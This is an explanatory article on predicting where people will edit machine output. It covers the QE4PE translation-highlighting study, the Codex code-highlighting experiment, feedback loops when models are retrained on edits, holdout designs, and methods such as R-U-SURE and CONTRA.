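| Recall | 12 / 20 = 0.60 | 4 / 10 = 0.40 |
| Λ_E | 0.30 / 0.05 = 6.0 | 0.10 / 0.0375 = 2.7 |
| Λ_H | 0.60 / 0.156 = 3.9 | 0.40 / 0.189 = 2.1 |

Sarti and colleagues call the last column a projection. They take the highlights from one condition and compare them with the edits of translators who saw none. Those edits cannot be a response to the highlights, so any overlap shows that the highlights predict edits. The difference between the columns is only an estimate of how much showing the highlights changed the editing, because the columns come from different people.

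### More edits in Italian, fewer in Dutch

The Italian translators edited 5% of the characters without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. The Dutch translators edited less with highlights, 9% to 11% of the characters compared with 14% without them.

The projection shows where the difference arose. The rates outside the highlights in this table come from dividing the precision by Λ_E.

| Language and highlights | Edited inside highlights: hidden | Shown | Edited elsewhere: hidden | Shown |
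|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, consensus | 18% | 37% | 3% | 8% |
| Italian, XCOMET | 14% | 28% | 4% | 14% |
| Italian, uncertainty | 11% | 25% | 4% | 11% |
| Dutch, consensus | 28% | 26% | 11% | 6% |
| Dutch, XCOMET | 28% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 22% | 20% | 12% | 8% |

Italian translators who saw highlights edited both highlighted and unhighlighted text more than those who worked without them. Dutch translators who saw highlights edited the highlighted text about as often as their colleagues without highlights did, but edited the rest much less.

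The highlights did predict edits. In the projection, XCOMET's highlights covered 35% of the Italian edits and 24% of the Dutch ones. The uncertainty highlights covered 37% and 31%, and random highlights 18% and 19%. Consensus highlights did best, at 55% and 40%. Sarti and colleagues found no significant difference in precision or recall between XCOMET and the translation model's uncertainty, even though XCOMET had been trained on human error marks. They had chosen dropout variance as the uncertainty measure partly because it agreed well with the earlier editors' changes to these same texts, which may have slightly inflated its results.

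QE4PE suggests that cultural factors may explain the difference between the two languages. The Dutch result could also be due to one translator, since only one Dutch translator in each speed group worked without highlights. The fast one changed 2% of the biomedical text and 7% of the social media text, the slow one 10% and 18%, and the average-speed one 19% and 32%. If we leave out the average-speed translator, the Dutch rate without highlights falls from 14% to about 9%, and the apparent effect of the highlights nearly disappears. The Italian increase is more robust, because even the Italian who edited most without highlights, at 5% and 14%, stayed below the average of every group that had them.

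No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Two-thirds of the translators who used highlights worked more slowly on biomedical texts with them than in a later task where nobody had them, by up to a factor of two. The same proportion worked faster with highlights on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues think a highlight on a medical term may prompt the translator to check it, whereas an awkward phrase in a post takes little time to fix.

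### Did the extra edits fix errors?

Other translators marked the errors left in 148 of the passages. These are the average numbers per version:

| | Italian, major | Italian, minor | Dutch, major | Dutch, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 55 | 95 | 39 | 95 |
| Edited without highlights | 19 | 79 | 24 | 77 |
| Consensus highlights | 6 | 38 | 32 | 88 |
| XCOMET highlights | 28 | 71 | 30 | 104 |
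| Uncertainty highlights | 42 | 77 | 18 | 66 |

The Italian translators with XCOMET's highlights edited three times as much text as those without highlights but left more major errors. The uncertainty highlights look even worse. Much of the extra editing therefore probably went into text that was already acceptable, which would mean the highlights raised the preference-edit rate. With three translators per row and one set of error marks, I would not read much into the order of the rows, which is quite different in Dutch. But the Italian error totals should have fallen if the extra edits had mainly removed errors, and they fell only with highlights taken from human editors.

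### Thirteen planted errors

People who mark errors afterwards miss some too, so their marks can't give a complete catch rate. Sarti and colleagues therefore also planted 13 critical errors in the translations, the same ones in both languages. They removed a negation, swapped numbers and corrupted acronyms, among other things. Each condition had six translators across the two languages, and the table gives the share who corrected the error.

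| Planted error | No highlights | Consensus | XCOMET | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film-style title translated literally | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text added | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |
| Negation removed | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Numbers swapped | 17% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Acronym changed | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| All 13 errors | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Errors with a highlight | – | 65% | 62% | 100% |

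Without highlights, the catch rate was 44%, which is low for professionals correcting critical errors. It also varied widely from error to error. Everyone removed the added text, but nobody without highlights corrected this acronym or two others in another passage. As with the "3" in the e-mail, a wrong acronym looks much like a right one, and checking it means going back to the source. An edit model trained on these translators' work would learn that such acronyms don't need editing.

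With highlights, the catch rate rose to between 60% and 63%. Sarti and colleagues describe this as 16 to 20% more errors corrected, by which they mean percentage points. For XCOMET, the gain was confined to errors it had highlighted in at least one language. For the three errors XCOMET missed in both languages, the catch rate was 36%, compared with 39% without highlights. The uncertainty highlights covered every planted error in both languages, but translators still left 40% of those errors in place.

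Planted errors measure the catch rate only for the kinds of errors someone thought to plant. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) reports catch rates for errors that a machine made in specialised texts. Translators changed 227 of 358 incorrect items, or 63%, and language-technology experts changed 285 of 353, or 81%. A quarter of the translators' edits (75 of 302) changed items that were already correct, and 26 of those 75 made the item worse. The true catch rates may be lower, because the count includes only errors that an evaluator noticed.

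### Why the translators saw no benefit

In a questionnaire after the main task, most translators rated the highlights as reasonably accurate but not useful. They generally said the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction". Only one translator who saw consensus highlights said they made the work faster and easier.

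The gain on planted errors contradicts this less directly than it seems to. An extra 16 to 19 percentage points on 13 errors is about two more corrections per translator, spread over 325 passages. Translators wouldn't notice that while working, but they would see every unnecessary highlight. Their accounts are less reliable on whether the highlights influenced them. The Italians with highlights edited more than twice as much as those without, and translators can't know which edits they would have made without them.

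### What happens when the edits become training data

If a company shows its translators predicted edits and then trains its next edit model on their corrections, the new labels will partly reflect the old model's predictions.

Suppose a word has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the catch rate without highlights is 0.44 and the preference-edit rate is 0.05, the edit likelihood is 0.10 × 0.44 + 0.90 × 0.05, or about 9%. If a highlight raises the two rates to 0.60 and 0.15, the edit likelihood becomes 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15, or about 20%. (The preference-edit rates are made up.) The word's chance of being wrong is still 10%, but the next model will learn that people edit words like it about twice as often.

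The Dutch figures suggest the opposite problem in text without highlights. If translators read it less carefully, they leave more errors in it, and the labels mark those errors as "kept". The next model trained on those labels would be even less likely to highlight such words.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence their own outcomes, and what happens when people keep retraining on the results. Imagine that people change a certain kind of word 10% of the time without a prediction, and that showing them a prediction adds half its value:

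edit likelihood = 0.10 + 0.5 × displayed prediction

The first model, trained on edits made without predictions, displays 10%, and people change 15% of the words. The next model displays 15%, and they change 17.5%. With further retraining, both figures approach 20%, because 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. An ordinary calibration check would find nothing wrong at that point, since the model predicts 20% and people change 20%, but half of those edits happen only because of the display. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable and work out when retraining reaches one.

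A similar effect appears in error marks. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had annotators revise marks that a GPT-4-based program had placed on German translations. Annotators who started from a blank text marked 0.45 errors per passage, while those who started from the program's 1.51 marks ended with 1.63. The correlation between the scores computed from two annotators' marks was 0.33 with a blank text and 0.67 with the program's marks. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the increase to the shared starting marks.

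Some translations contained planted nonsense ("the meeting squirrels are never") that was deliberately left unmarked, to check whether annotators were simply accepting the program's output. They weren't. Annotators who saw the program's marks found the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those who didn't, so the marks may well have made them more careful. Zouhar and colleagues still advise against this method when the labels will be used to evaluate error-detecting programs, because the labels are biased towards the program that supplied the marks.

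Sarti and colleagues publicly released 15 sets of edits per language. When they later used this data to compare word-scoring methods, they included only the six sets made without highlights, to avoid favouring the methods that had influenced the other nine.

### Holding back some of the highlights

A company that wants to keep retraining its model needs a steady supply of edits made without highlights. Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem. A high risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, which lowers the risk. A new score trained on the outcomes would underestimate the danger for these patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the score for a random group of patients and training the new score only on their data.

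For translation, this would work as follows:

1. Run the edit model on every document and store its predictions.
2. Choose a small share of documents at random and show them without highlights.
3. Compare the stored predictions with the edits to those documents, as in the projection. This tests the predictions without the influence of the display.
4. Compare edit rates in the two groups at the same predicted probability. The difference is the effect of the display.
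5. Train or recalibrate the next model on the documents without highlights.

A held-out group of words without highlights has to be set up deliberately. Words that happened to get no highlight in an ordinary document can't replace it, because the model predicted they were unlikely to contain errors and the translator may have skimmed them because of the highlights nearby. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make the same point about patients who received a score but no treatment.

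Held-out documents, however, lose any benefit of the highlights. If highlights raise the catch rate from 44% to 60% and 5% of documents go without them, the overall catch rate falls by 0.8 percentage points. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total loss need only grow in proportion to N^(2/3) for N cases, so a thousand times as many cases would mean about a hundred times the loss. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the text. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) requires that withholding a score create no unacceptable risk of harm. A translated drug leaflet might not meet that condition, but a Reddit post easily would.

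Randomising by document lets us compare each translator's work with and without highlights, which avoids the problem of the Dutch translator who edited heavily. But habits can carry over from one document to the next. Zouhar and colleagues found that annotators kept 84% of the program's marks just before a passage containing nonsense that the program had not marked, and 73% just after it. Translators used to highlights may likewise read a document without them less carefully than translators who have never had them, so a few translators should work without highlights throughout.

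Even with a perfect held-out group, the edits would show only how often translators change text without highlights. The next model would still learn from those edits that wrong acronyms need no correction, because translators without highlights almost never corrected them. Planting errors in the texts given to both groups would reveal which errors translators miss, and would also show whether highlights lead them to correct more of the errors or only to make more edits.

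## Highlighting code that programmers are likely to change: the Codex experiment

Code is easier to check than a translation because anyone can run it against tests. Vasconcelos and colleagues used such tests to compare two kinds of highlight. They gave 30 programmers faulty code to repair and highlighted either the tokens that other programmers had tended to change or the tokens with a low generation probability. They measured how long the repairs took and how many tests the repaired code passed.

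Vasconcelos and colleagues ran the experiment in 2022 and posted the full preprint in February 2023. They generated the code in June 2022 with code-davinci-002, a version of Codex. It contains mistakes that current models seldom make, so the size of the benefit may differ with newer models. The contrast between the two kinds of highlight remains more relevant, because today's language models still assign a probability to each token.

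### An edit model for three programs

The tasks came from the "easy" section of LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted code that was useful but imperfect, and settled on three programs:

| Task | What the program should do | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ugly Number | Check whether a number has no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5 | Syntax that Python doesn't have, and the wrong function name |
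| Base 7 | Write a number in base 7 | An extra "0" in every answer |
| Most Common Word | Find the most frequent word that is not on a banned list | An undefined type name and one small slip in the logic |

Nine other programmers corrected the code to provide data for the edit model, with six working on each task. A token counted as edited if the programmer changed, deleted or commented out at least one character of it. Its edit likelihood was the share of the six who did so, and it was highlighted if at least four did.

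This edit model only records what six people did to each piece of code in three programs, so it can't predict edits to a fourth. The experiment tested it on the same code, a setup that Vasconcelos and colleagues called a "best-case perfectly-calibrated scenario" in a 2022 workshop paper. The experiment can therefore show how much good edit predictions would help a programmer, but not whether anyone can make them for new code.

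The other kind of highlight marked every token with a generation probability of 69.4% or less. The researchers chose this cut-off so that both kinds covered about the same amount of text, roughly 200 characters across the three programs.

### Why generation probability marks the wrong tokens

The Ugly Number program's logic was correct. It divides the number by 2 as many times as possible, then by 3, then by 5, and checks whether the result is 1. For example, 60 reduces to 30, 15, 5 and finally 1, so it is ugly, while 14 reduces only to 7, so it is not.

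Codex wrote the program in Ruby, but the programmers needed Python. Ruby uses the keyword `end` to close each loop and condition. Python has no such keyword, so the programmers had to delete all six uses of it. Most of the edit model's highlights were in this program.

Generation probability is a poor guide to this mistake. Once a Ruby program has opened a loop, it needs an `end`, so a good model should give that token a probability close to 1. The variable name `num_arr` is harmless, but new names tend to get low probabilities.

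The start of a block has the same problem. Suppose there are two equally good ways to write a loop, one beginning with `while` and the other with `until`, and that the rest of the line is nearly certain once the first word is there:

P(line) = P(first token) × P(second token | first) × P(third token | first two) × … ≈ 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.99 × …

The uncertainty about which loop to write affects only the first token's probability. That probability is 0.5, which is below the cut-off, so the token is highlighted whichever loop the model writes, even if both are correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that the low-probability highlights were concentrated at the starts and ends of such sequences, on comparisons such as `<=`, and on new variable names.

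Codex probably also lacked the information to avoid these mistakes. The task description that Vasconcelos and colleagues quote doesn't mention Python. If the prompt contained nothing else, replacing Ruby with Python and renaming the function from `is_ugly` to `isUgly`, as the tests required, were both ungrounded edits. Nearly every programmer would make them, but a model couldn't infer from its input that they were needed. This code could therefore have a high edit likelihood even if Codex had no ability to detect its own errors.

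### What the highlights changed

The 30 programmers in the main experiment all worked for a large American technology company. Half had more than five years' experience with Python, and 16 had never used an AI code-completion tool. Each did all three tasks in random order, one without highlights and one with each kind of highlight, and had ten minutes per task. They believed they were trying three different AI tools.

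| | No highlights | Generation probability | Edit model | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes, capped at 10 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 | Edit model faster than generation probability |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% | None |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 | Fewer with edit model than without highlights |
| Mental workload, 0 to 100 | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 | None |
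| Usefulness of highlights, 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 | Edit model rated higher |

The edit model's highlights saved time compared with no highlights, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06 in the workshop paper). Low-probability highlights were not significantly better than no highlights on any of these measures. One participant said there were so many of them that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

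The ten-minute limit was too short for 70% of people without highlights, 70% with low-probability highlights, and 44% with highlights from the edit model. The average times count anyone who ran out of time as taking exactly ten minutes, so Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that the true gap between the two kinds of highlight is larger.

The same figures give the average time of those who did finish. Without highlights it was

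(9.28 − 0.70 × 10) / 0.30 = 7.6 minutes

and the equivalent sum gives about 8.6 minutes with low-probability highlights and 7.5 with the edit model. So people who finished with the edit model were hardly faster than people who finished without highlights; there were just more of them. That doesn't mean the highlights saved no time, because the extra finishers may well have been slower programmers who would otherwise have hit the limit.

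Everyone who finished Base 7 or Most Common Word in time passed all the tests, whatever highlights they had. The 50% pass rate therefore adds little evidence beyond the finding that more people finished.

Another reason for caution is that a syntax checker, which needs no record of anyone's edits, may provide some of the same benefit. Python won't run a program full of stray `end`s, and an ordinary programming editor would underline them. One participant found the edit model's highlights particularly useful because the editor in the experiment gave so little feedback about errors.

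### Did the highlights predict edits or cause them?

The tokens marked by the edit model survived unchanged 35.3% of the time when programmers saw the highlights, and 53.5% of the time when they saw none. Comparing the same tokens with and without the display is the idea behind the projection in QE4PE. Expressed as edits, the figures are:

| Tokens | Changed with highlights shown | Changed with no highlights shown |
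|---|---|---|
| Marked by the edit model | 65% | 47% |
| Marked for low generation probability | 26% | 23% |
| All tokens | – | 21% |

The right-hand column shows how well each method predicted programmers' edits. Programmers who saw no highlights changed the tokens selected by the edit model more than twice as often as the average token, but changed low-probability tokens only slightly more often than average. Showing the highlights raised the rate of changes by 18 percentage points for the edit model's tokens and 3 for the low-probability tokens. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that a highlight affects behaviour only if it marks code that a programmer would plausibly consider changing.

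The 18 points may not all come from programmers changing tokens because they were highlighted. Most of the highlighted tokens kept the program from working, and people who got further in ten minutes had time to remove more of them.

What happened to the rest of the code? Vasconcelos and colleagues report that unmarked tokens survived 87.1% of the time with the edit model's highlights, compared with 79.3% for tokens in the condition without highlights. But the 79.3% includes the faulty tokens that the edit model would have marked. Their averages allow a fairer comparison. If s is the share of tokens that the edit model marked, then

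0.353 × s + 0.871 × (1 − s) = 0.753

where 0.753 is the overall survival rate with these highlights, so s is about 0.23. For the condition without highlights, let u be the survival rate of the tokens that the edit model would have left unmarked:

0.535 × 0.23 + u × 0.77 = 0.793

That makes u about 0.87, the same as with highlights. The calculation is approximate because the mix of tasks differed slightly between conditions. Programmers seem to have edited the unmarked code as much as they would have without highlights, unlike the Dutch translators who edited unmarked text less when they had highlights.

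The table also casts doubt on the "perfect" calibration. The edit model marked tokens that at least 67% of the first programmers had changed, yet only 47% of the new programmers changed them without prompting. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this gap to the small number of editors and perhaps the time limit. If half of all programmers would change a certain token, the chance that at least four out of six editors do so is 22/64, or 34%, so about a third of such tokens would get a highlight by chance.

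With the highlights on display, the rate rose to 65%, so checking calibration on those edits alone would have hidden most of the gap.

### The missing case in Base 7

The edit model marked the extra "0" in the Base 7 program. Deleting it makes the program pass its tests but leaves one edge case wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues don't name the case, but an input of zero is a likely candidate.

A program can write a number in base 7 by dividing by 7 repeatedly and reading the remainders in reverse order. For 100, the divisions give 14 remainder 2, then 2 remainder 0, then 0 remainder 2, so the answer is 202. A program that keeps dividing until it reaches 0 does no divisions when the input is 0, so it returns an empty answer. If that is the failure, the "0" that programmers deleted was wrong for every input except 0.

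An edit model learns about such a case only if its editors address it. The programmers who supplied the edits also had unit tests, so they had little reason to keep looking for problems once a program passed. Even an editor who noticed the problem might have fixed it by adding a line, which this edit model would not have recorded because it had no rule like Gros and Devanbu's for handling insertions.

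Eight people in the main experiment made the incomplete repair and submitted it:

| | No highlights | Generation probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted the incomplete repair | 2 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| Their average time in minutes | 7.5 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

People with the edit model's highlights were quicker to submit it, which could mean that they trusted the highlights too much. Several participants said in interviews that they had assumed unmarked code was correct. But programmers made the same mistake in all three conditions, and with two or three people in each, the differences could easily be due to chance. Vasconcelos and colleagues call this analysis "exploratory and inconclusive". They worry that highlights could shift misplaced trust from the code to the highlighting. Microsoft's *Visual uncertainty highlighting*, a page of design guidance, presents edit highlights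 as a possible way to reduce overreliance on AI, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with users.

### Later attempts to highlight code

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models, but the case against relying on generation probability has held up. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five ways of estimating uncertainty about generated code, and those that need only a single pass through the model correlate weakly with whether the code is correct. New tools still display token probabilities. *TokenScope* (Fard, 2026) presents one that aligns them with the structure of the program, so that programmers can see which parts were uncertain and explore what the model might have written instead.

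*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025), the closest successor, filters the writing model's uncertainty instead of replacing it with predicted edits. It starts from entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Like low generation probability, high entropy flags variable names and debugging messages. Entropy can also be low where programmers should be careful, because an unsafe function may be the most common choice in the training data.

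HiLDe therefore checks how each alternative token would change the code. The model that wrote the code completes the line with the alternative in place, and a second language model classifies the difference as minor, such as a new variable name, or significant, such as a safer way to protect passwords. HiLDe removes the highlight from any point where all the alternatives are minor.

Eighteen programmers each did two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant. With HiLDe, their code had 31% fewer security flaws, an average of 2.67 compared with 3.89. They spent 76 seconds considering a suggestion before accepting it, compared with 36. HiLDe also explained the alternatives and let programmers switch to one with a keystroke, so the highlights may account for only part of the improvement.

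One task required the program to store passwords. Every programmer who used the ordinary assistant for this task protected the passwords badly, even though nearly all the solutions in the study passed their basic tests. An edit model trained on that work would learn that the password code needs no changes, just as one trained on the QE4PE translators' edits would learn to leave wrong acronyms alone.

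### Learning from usage logs

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose using the logs of products such as GitHub Copilot to train an edit model that works on new code. Copilot already tracked edits to its suggestions to measure performance, so the data existed. The researchers leave it to others to show that a model trained this way would predict edits well enough to help.

Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, have since collected data much like what the researchers in the Codex experiment had in mind. A popular extension for a code editor saved the working file whenever a developer paused for a second. From these files, Liang and colleagues extracted 53,614 pairs, each containing code suggested by a language model and the same code after a developer edited it. The pairs came from 1,141 developers and 20 models.

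Developers abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes. This is a problem for an edit model that labels tokens, because when a developer deletes a 40-token suggestion with one bad token, all 40 tokens are labeled as changed. Unless the model treated complete deletions separately, it would learn mainly which suggestions people throw away.

The remaining edits also mix several motives. A language model sorted the saved versions by the kind of change:

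| Kind of change | Share of saved versions |
|---|---|
| Changing what the code does | 56% |
| Improving its quality, for example by fixing syntax or adding comments | 14% |
| Customising it, for example by renaming variables or changing printed text | 10% |
| Removing the suggestion | 9% |

Developers usually rename variables out of preference and fix syntax to correct an error. The largest group of edits, those that change what the code does, could be either preferences or corrections, because the developer may be adding a feature they thought of later or repairing a bug. The files came without tests, so Liang and colleagues couldn't check whether the original code was wrong or whether the edit fixed it. The data also leave out suggestions that developers rejected outright, where the most obvious failures may be concentrated.

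Half of the editing histories lasted more than 50 minutes, and the longest lasted 283 days. Later edits are harder to interpret, so anyone who trains an edit model on such data has to decide how long after a suggestion a change still counts as a judgment of it.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict the edits. They made the task easier by showing each model the developer's first edit, and the model then had to write the final version. On 15 problems written for the test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, with an average score of 0.71 out of 1. The best small model trained on the developers' edits scored 0.53.

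The small models needlessly changed an average of 1.5 lines, compared with 3.5 for the leading general-purpose models, which often undid the developer's edit and restored the original suggestion. This is encouraging for learning from logs where code needs no change. But an edit model has to predict before the developer has changed anything, so it can't use the first edit to infer what the developer wants.

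## Edits that come from unclear requests: R-U-SURE and EditRecBench

People also change output that is correct on one reading of their request but not the one they meant. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. If a chatbot puts Holloway in a quiz and the user replaces him with Johansson, the recorded edit looks just like the correction of a factual mistake.

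This edit adds to the preference-edit rate if Holloway is judged against the question as written, which he correctly answers, but it counts as a caught error if he is judged against what the user meant. The catch rate for such mismatches is probably high when they are visible, because users already know what they meant. Edits should therefore be better evidence of misread intentions than of wrong acronyms. In code the mismatch can be harder to see. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program may handle an edge case in a way the developer never wanted, and that fixing this takes more work once other code depends on it.

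### Doubt about the request and doubt about the answer

For a request x, an answer Y and a reading C of the request, the entropy of a model's answers splits into two parts:

H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + H(Y | x, C)

The first part is the doubt that would disappear if the user said which reading they meant. The second is what would remain.

Suppose a model answers Holloway half the time and Johansson half the time, which is one bit of entropy. If it always gives the right name once the user specifies the film, the whole bit comes from the unclear request, and a clarifying question would resolve it. But if the user had already named the film and the answers still split evenly, the whole bit comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and it would have to look up the answer. The answers alone don't distinguish the two cases. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing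 Reliable LLMs* (2025) criticises INTENT-SIM, an existing method meant to identify when a clarifying question would help, because it measures the total uncertainty from both sources.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests 16 uncertainty measures on 539 questions, each in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one that lacks a detail needed to answer it. Averaged over five models, every measure worked best on the first version. Having several right answers raised the uncertainty scores, even when the model gave one of them. When a detail was missing, the models usually settled on one reading and answered consistently, so they looked less uncertain than when they got a clear question wrong. A separate signal for ambiguity seems to help, since *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding one improved error prediction.

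### How R-U-SURE chooses what to mark

Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023), in *R-U-SURE?*, treat the whole problem as doubt about what the programmer wants. Like the edit model in the Codex experiment, their system marks the parts of a code suggestion that a programmer is likely to change, but it needs no record of anyone's edits:

1. A language model writes several completions of the same unfinished file (31 in the main test).
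2. The system takes the most probable completion as its suggestion.
3. It treats each of the completions, including the suggestion itself, as something the programmer might want to write.
4. For each of these possible intents, it finds the edits that would turn the suggestion into it and scores how useful the suggestion would have been.
5. It labels each part of the suggestion SURE or UNSURE so that the average score is as high as possible.

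The score, or utility, depends on what happens to each piece of the suggestion:

| Label | Programmer keeps it | Programmer deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| SURE | +1 | −1 |
| UNSURE | +0.7 | −0.3 |

Text that the programmer adds counts as zero. The idea behind the numbers is that people double-check UNSURE text, so it saves them less time when it is right and costs them less when it is wrong. If a share p of the possible intents keep a token, its average score is

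SURE: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

UNSURE: 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3

SURE scores higher than UNSURE only if p, the share of samples that keep the token, is above 0.7. An UNSURE label therefore means that at least 30% of the samples would change the token. This is an edit likelihood with a cut-off, but it is based on simulated edits instead of real ones.

Take a programmer who has begun to describe a function. The model samples "Sort users by name", "Sort users by age" and plain "Sort users", and the system suggests the first. Counting one point per word, the possible labellings include these:

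| Words marked UNSURE | If the programmer wants "by name" | If "by age" | If plain "Sort users" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.00 |
| "name" | 3.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.37 |
| "by name" | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.40 |
| All four | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.80 |

The system marks "by name". If the programmer wants to sort by country, the score is still 2.4 even though no sample mentioned countries, because the samples only have to disagree about the part the programmer would change.

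The full version counts characters instead of words and makes the marked regions fit the structure of the program. It also subtracts 5 points for each edit that starts in SURE text, 0.25 for each edit that starts in UNSURE text, and 0.75 for each new UNSURE region. These penalties let it mark a gap where code is missing, even if the programmer would keep everything on either side.

A suggestion with N tokens has up to 2ᴺ labellings, too many to try one by one. Johnson and colleagues first find the best labelling for each sample separately, then adjust the scores step by step to push the samples towards one common labelling. In over 85% of cases, this provably finds the best common labelling. The whole process took between a second and a minute, which is slow for suggestions shown while someone is typing.

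### A test against real files

Johnson and colleagues cut 45,000 unfinished programs out of existing Java, JavaScript, C++ and Python files. They used what came next in each original file as a proxy for the programmer's intent, so "changed" here means that the suggestion differed from the file.

| Method | Changed code marked | Unchanged code left unmarked | Harmonic mean of the two | Utility gained over no marks |
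|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as much as possible | 91% | 7% | 13% | 81.8 |
| Mark tokens with a probability below 0.7 | 64% | 65% | 64% | 58.4 |
| Mark everything once the running probability is below 0.5 | 89% | 27% | 42% | 83.3 |
| R-U-SURE | 86% | 62% | 72% | 84.4 |

R-U-SURE beats token probabilities partly because it avoids the problem the Codex highlights had with the start of a block. If other samples use a different approach, they lack the entire line, not just its uncertain first token.

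The last column is less impressive, since R-U-SURE earns 84.4 points and marking nearly everything earns 81.8. The gap is probably small because the suggestions needed so many changes. R-U-SURE also marks 38% of the code that needed no change. No programmers took part, so it is unknown whether they would tolerate that many marks.

In one published example, the model wrote an incorrect function for converting binary numbers to decimal, and R-U-SURE marked all the incorrect parts. But the request was clear, and three test cases specified the correct answers. The samples differed in how they did the conversion, not in what they were meant to do. So R-U-SURE can find some errors, but the programmer can't tell from an UNSURE mark whether to make a decision or look for a bug.

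### What samples from one model leave out

R-U-SURE assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its samples vary as programmers' real intentions do. Johnson and colleagues checked this by scoring the marked suggestions against one extra sample from the same model. The suggestions averaged 109 against the extra sample and 84 against the real file, so the samples resembled one another more than they resembled what the programmer had written.

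A model also cannot sample a reading that it has not learned about. If it has only learned about the 2016 *Jungle Book*, all 31 samples will name Johansson, and R-U-SURE will label her SURE even for a user who meant the 1967 film. Tang and colleagues use "world ambiguity" for the readings that a question allows and "model ambiguity" for the readings that a particular model can answer. In their tests, larger models covered more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of covering them all.

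Errors can be just as uniform. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called an error self-consistent if all 15 repeated it. A detector based on disagreement between samples had an area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Larger models made fewer of the other errors but about as many self-consistent ones. The models were from 2024, so the frequencies may have changed, but comparing samples still can't reveal a mistake that every sample contains.

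A second model might reveal errors that the first makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Mixing samples from several models into R-U-SURE would be an obvious thing to try.

### Separating a choice from a bug

Fang and colleagues try to distinguish unclear requests from plain mistakes. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, asks the user a question when programs sampled from the same request behave differently. In their tests with four models, only 17% of its questions matched a new question on the benchmark's list of necessary ones. They argue that coding errors can make programs behave differently even when the request is clear.

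CONTRA, their alternative, assumes a particular answer from the user before sampling programs. For the question "Sort by what?", it would write three programs that sort by name and three that sort by age, and run all six on the same inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs in a group agree on it, which filters out isolated bugs. CONTRA keeps the question if the two groups' agreed outputs differ on at least one input.

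Its questions were right 45% of the time, and it found 38% of the necessary ones, compared with 28% for ClarifyGPT. Several other filters contribute to these results. With GPT-5-mini, precision fell from 36% to 28% without the program comparison, and to 26% without a check for questions that the request already answers.

Another option is to leave the uncertain part blank. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, studied 3 million interactions with a code-completion tool. In 61% of them, programmers either edited a suggestion after accepting it or rejected it and then wrote something more than 80% similar. Zhu and colleagues trained models to put a placeholder where the programmer has to decide. In their simplest analysis, a placeholder is the better choice when

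probability of the best guess < 1 − (cost of filling a placeholder / cost of correcting a wrong guess)

If filling in a placeholder takes 30% as much effort as correcting a mistake, the confidence cut-off is 0.7, the same as R-U-SURE's. But the models were often confident about wrong details, so Zhu and colleagues trained them on edit logs and editing effort instead of applying the formula directly. This cut the expected editing effort by 19% to 50%. A placeholder works well for a choice that belongs to the programmer, but less well when the model doesn't know what a library function is called, because the programmer may not know either.

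### Predicting the next request: EditRecBench

People often ask a chatbot to change its draft instead of editing it themselves. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tests whether a model can predict these requests. Its benchmark, EditRecBench, gives a model a real conversation up to the chatbot's latest draft, which may be code, a document, a list or an e-mail. The model then writes five guesses at what the user will ask to change, which an application could show as buttons.

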